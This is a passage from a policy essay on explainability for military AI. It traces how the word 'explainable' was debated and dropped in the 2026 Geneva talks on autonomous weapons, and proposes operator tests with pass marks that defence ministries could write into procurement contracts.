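The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal wording on what a user must be able to do, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under its rules for high-risk civilian systems, users must be able to interpret a system's output, and supervisors must be able to stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. If a company sells the same image classifier to an army and a border police force, the Act can apply to the police version only. A defence ministry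 can still copy the civilian wording into its contracts.

Governments can change their own policies without anyone else's agreement. In January 2026, for example, the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that put much more weight on speed. Suppliers and testers therefore have to check which version of a policy is in force before relying on any quotation from it.

### How "explainable" entered the Geneva drafts

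A treaty would be harder to change. The Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva has spent years working on a possible treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and the group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons, so even the strictest wording would not have applied to a list of suspects that a person has to approve.

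The closest thing to explainability in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 was a recommendation that states provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". The draft also said states should use testing and training to make sure people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in an online consultation in January regretted that the draft had no language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the passage on interfaces in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, because the passage would help users' functional understanding of a weapon.

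By July, paragraph 39(c) of the draft report contained all four terms. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats that clause, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, as a way to implement the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

The clause's paragraph number is not enough to identify its wording. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists draft reports from 7 July and 3 September and separate suggestions from the Chair. The clause was 39(c) in the July draft, 40(c) in the Chair's suggestions and 39(c) again in the September draft, with different wording each time.

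The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of transcripts made by speech-recognition software, records the arguments over the clause. The transcripts contain errors, such as "Slovakia, Robert" for "Stop Killer Robots", but several delegates read their amendments aloud, so most of the clause is clear. Under the 2 September version, states should ensure that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions operate in a predictable and reliable manner, and that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. The word "should" made this only a recommendation, and the text containing it was not a treaty.

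### What the delegations disagreed about

Pakistan made the fullest case for the four terms. It argued that people can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability) and the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). After the attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish who was accountable. Brazil divided the terms in the same way. So two of the strongest supporters of "explainable" wanted it mainly for investigators, and relied on predictability for the person deciding on the attack. Their position is closer to Wood's than the argument over the word suggests.

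One of the opponents' two main complaints was that the terms had no agreed meaning. Russia offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. India was willing to discuss "predictable" and "reliable", but objected that "explainable" and "traceable" were not terms of humanitarian law and that designers would not know what they required. Israel had similar doubts, and the United Arab Emirates pointed out that the terms had no common technical or legal definition.

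The other complaint was that the clause went beyond the law. The United States argued that no rule of humanitarian law requires anyone to understand a weapon in the abstract. It wanted the text to tie understanding to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and to focus on testing whether the weapon was reliable. This position is consistent with the reading that the law requires a reasonable decision but doesn't specify how people must reach it.

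Ireland replied that existing law was "a floor, not a ceiling", and that the convention's protocol on mines already contained engineering requirements that general humanitarian law does not. Under the protocol's technical annex, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a back-up mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. States have therefore agreed on measurable limits for a weapon before. It is less obvious what to count for an explanation than for a mine, which either explodes or doesn't.

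Many delegations would have accepted the clause with a qualifier. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had removed "adequately" because some states found it ambiguous. Turkey wanted it back, arguing that no one can guarantee that a learning system will be completely predictable. France added that total explainability might be neither possible nor necessary. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia and Singapore agreed that afternoon. Australia gave the most useful reason. It wanted a weapon to be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement that keeps its use lawful. That at least ties "adequately" to a purpose a tester could work with.

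Peru and Mexico supported the terms "explainable" and "traceable". Britain asked who the explanation was for, and wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. It also suggested keeping only "explainable" because it found "traceable" confusing. Engineers use that word for reconstructing the data and logic behind an output, but Britain thought delegates might take it to mean tracing a weapon back to a responsible person.

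### The adopted report and the Review Conference

The next draft, which the Chair circulated on 3 September, kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". He also changed the start of the paragraph so that states would ensure that people could understand a weapon's capabilities and effects. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he did this because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. He was right, but a state can more easily claim that a weapon is understandable than show that its operators understand it.

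According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Chile, Pakistan, Austria, Peru and Stop Killer Robots all regretted that the word "explainable" had been removed from the clause. None of these states refused to accept the report because of it. Peru came closest, suggesting that the word should return if others wanted to delete more of the clause. The United States and Israel wanted to delete the rest, though the United States was willing to work on the concepts. Pakistan, Ireland, Switzerland and others defended what was left.

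Earlier that afternoon, before the debate on the clause, a speaker from Nottingham University had proposed definitions for all four terms. Russia had complained the day before that their meaning was unclear. The speaker's definition of explainability was understanding the weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. This is better than leaving the term undefined, but it doesn't specify who has to understand these things or how quickly. After the debate, the Chair left the clause for further work.

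The group adopted its report on 4 September (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Shortly before that, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and did not require anyone to share source code or training data. Turkey also placed legal reviews in paragraph 37 instead of 38, so the paragraphs had moved again. Delegates finalised the text after that session, so the report itself (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) is the source for the exact wording.

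The Chair summarised the result the following week, in a meeting covered by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood", but used none of the four terms. "Explainable" was probably not restored in the final hours, because its opponents had not changed their position and its supporters were mostly trying to keep the other words. His summary doesn't show whether "predictable" and "traceable" were kept.

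Campaigners and several states saw the report as a basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls it sufficient for negotiations, although it doesn't fully reflect the delegates' progress. Austria argued that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) had pointed out in August that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a binding instrument but might still find it in their interest to agree on a set of elements.

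The group's report asked the convention's Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). According to Løvold, Russia and the United States blocked legal rules there, and the conference left the legal status of any eventual instrument unsettled. The next round of talks therefore doesn't start from a commitment to a treaty, and the Geneva wording on understanding is not binding. For now, operators will get a usable explanation only if defence ministries require it from their suppliers.

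### What a buyer can specify

A ministry could start from IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE. The standard distinguishes five groups of people, including users and accident investigators, and defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each. For users, the levels above 0 are roughly these:

1. A manual with general principles and example situations.
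2. Interactive training material.
3. A function that explains, on request, what the system has just done.
4. A function that explains what the system would do in a situation the user describes.
5. Continuous explanations that adapt to the user and the circumstances.

The levels let a buyer set different requirements for different systems. The crew of a ship's missile defence can't query it during an attack, so they need good training material and a way to try out hypothetical situations beforehand. An analyst with a list of suspects needs an explanation of each entry, and investigators need detailed records from both systems.

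A contract that specifies level 3 is much clearer than one that asks for "appropriate understanding". But a tester checking for level 3 only has to establish that the function exists. A screen with a "Why?" button could pass even if its answers led operators to approve more mistakes.

Testers could ask operators whether they understand the system. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supports the Pentagon's testers, published a nine-item questionnaire for this in 2020. Its items include how well people understand a system's limitations and how comfortable they are relying on it. The answers are easy to collect and can reveal a confusing screen. They can't show whether operators are right about the limitations, since someone who has read a fluent but false explanation may give the highest rating. Testers have to give operators tasks to find out whether their understanding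 is correct.

### Predicting the system

The simplest task is to show operators a new case and ask them to predict the system's output. Operators who understand the system should do better than people who know only about vehicles.

A high score for predicting a system's outputs does not necessarily show that an operator understands the system. Suppose a system labels 100 pictures and gets 80 right. An expert on vehicles who has never seen the system will identify every vehicle correctly and expect the system to do the same, so the expert will predict 80 of its outputs correctly. An operator who knows that the system mistakes logging trucks for launchers might predict 76 of the 80 correct outputs and 14 of the 20 errors, for a total of 90.

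| | Correct outputs predicted (of 80) | Errors predicted (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle expert | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Trained operator | 76 | 14 | 90 |

The two have fairly similar totals, but only the operator has any idea when the system will fail. Testers should therefore report predictions of errors separately and include plenty of them. They can also ask whether the alert would remain if one thing in the picture changed, for example if the second vehicle drove away. Someone who has learned a counterfactual explanation should be able to answer.

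For autonomous weapons, the most important test is probably whether operators can predict what the weapon will do, because they have to do so before they activate it. Testers could have asked Patriot crews in 2003 whether the system might classify a descending friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. A crew that answered no would have needed more training before going to Iraq.

With a decision support system, passing this test isn't enough. The radiologists in DARPA's programme learned to predict an algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. An analyst could likewise predict the system's output about a man exactly without knowing whether it is true.

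### Telling right from wrong in the time available

The second task is closer to the analyst's real work. Testers show operators a recommendation with its explanation, give them a fixed time and record whether they accept it. One useful measure is

discrimination = share of right recommendations accepted − share of wrong recommendations accepted

In the earlier example of 100 alerts, operators without an explanation accepted 80 per cent of the correct alerts and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, a difference of 30 points. With explanation A they accepted 90 per cent of both, so the difference fell to zero. With explanation B the difference rose to 80 points. A requirement for a positive difference would have ruled out explanation A.

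The contract should also limit the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept, since those can kill civilians. Suppose the ministry wants 95 per cent confidence that this share is below one in ten. The number of wrong recommendations the test must contain depends on how many of them operators accept:

| Wrong recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
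| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

If the system is wrong once in 20 times, a test with 29 errors needs 580 recommendations, which would take one operator almost ten hours at 60 seconds each. It is better to save time by using more operators than by making half the recommendations wrong. Operators would soon notice so many errors and become more suspicious than they would be at work. If 29 people each review 20 recommendations, each person needs only 20 minutes and errors remain as rare as in the field. Some people should get no errors and others two, or they will learn to look for exactly one. The result describes the group as a whole, and a particular operator may be much worse.

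One in ten is not a very strict limit. In the area where 49 of 68 alerts were false, operators who barely met the limit would approve about five civilian objects. To show that operators accept fewer than one wrong recommendation in 100, testers would need them to reject 299 wrong recommendations in a row, which would take about 100 hours of operators' time at the same error rate. That is practical for a major system, although a small force may not have enough trained operators. The law sets no number, so the ministry has to choose the limit and defend it.

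Testers also need to know what the explanation itself contributed. A comparison group should have the same training, evidence and time but no explanation, leaving those 60 seconds free for checking. Another group could see explanations swapped between cases. If people do as well with the swapped explanations, the real ones aren't helping them. An explanation should pass the fidelity tests on the model before these comparisons, because operators might do well for a while with a false one.

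The test's time limit has to match the job. A screen that helps operators when they have 60 seconds may hinder them when they have 20, so testers should run the task at both the usual pace and the busiest pace commanders expect. If operators pass only at 60 seconds, the ministry also learns how many reviewers the system needs.

Testers often can't establish which recommendations on a list of suspects are right, but they can plant faults in realistic files, such as an outdated address, a mistranslated message or a phone that two brothers share. They can then count how many of these faults analysts find with and without the explanation. This tests whether analysts can catch the kinds of mistakes that would put a civilian on the list, though not whether the list is accurate.

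### Recognising the system's limits

An operator can pass the first two tasks in familiar conditions and still rely on the system where nobody has tested it. In the third task, testers mix ordinary cases with ones outside the system's limits, such as pictures from a new camera, a vehicle the model has no category for, or a record with a source missing. Operators must decide whether they can rely on the system at all and, if not, say why.

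Here too, testers have to score both ordinary cases and cases outside the limits. If there are 20 of each, an operator who rejects everything catches all 20 cases outside the limits but also throws away 20 usable outputs. Testers should leave out the software's warning in some cases, because operators will otherwise learn only to read it. The results would also show how much operators depend on the warning.

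This is the most useful task to repeat after an update. For the truck model, the new test would include an uncovered launcher standing alone, which version 1 flagged and version 2 misses. Operators who still expect an alert have not learned the change described in the notice. The retest could take 15 minutes, and a commander could require it before a unit uses the new version.

No published national policy or Geneva draft discussed here sets a pass mark for any of these tasks. British policy already requires designers to build in ways of understanding a system's outputs, and the US directive requires realistic tests, so either country could add such tasks to its acceptance trials without new law.

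### What outsiders can't check

The policies are public, but most of the evidence that would show whether a system meets them is secret. Outsiders usually can't see what appears on an operator's screen, which cases testers chose, how often operators accepted wrong recommendations, which version went into the field, or whether a commander gave operators less time than they had in trials. This is why the dispute over Lavender remains unsettled.

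The Geneva texts would have made little difference here, because the December 2025 draft only encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to the protection of national security and commercial secrets.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who learned which disguises fool the system and its operators would use them, so a ministry can't publish its test pictures. It could publish the number of operators, the time limit, the number of wrong recommendations and the share of those that operators accepted. An enemy might learn something even from these figures about a small system with one purpose, but the risk seems modest for a tool with 100,000 users.

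Readers would still have to trust that the ministry had included difficult cases. Auditors or parliamentary committee members with security clearance could inspect the cases and confirm this without describing them. The ministry could also announce the pass mark before the trials, making it harder to lower quietly after a bad result.
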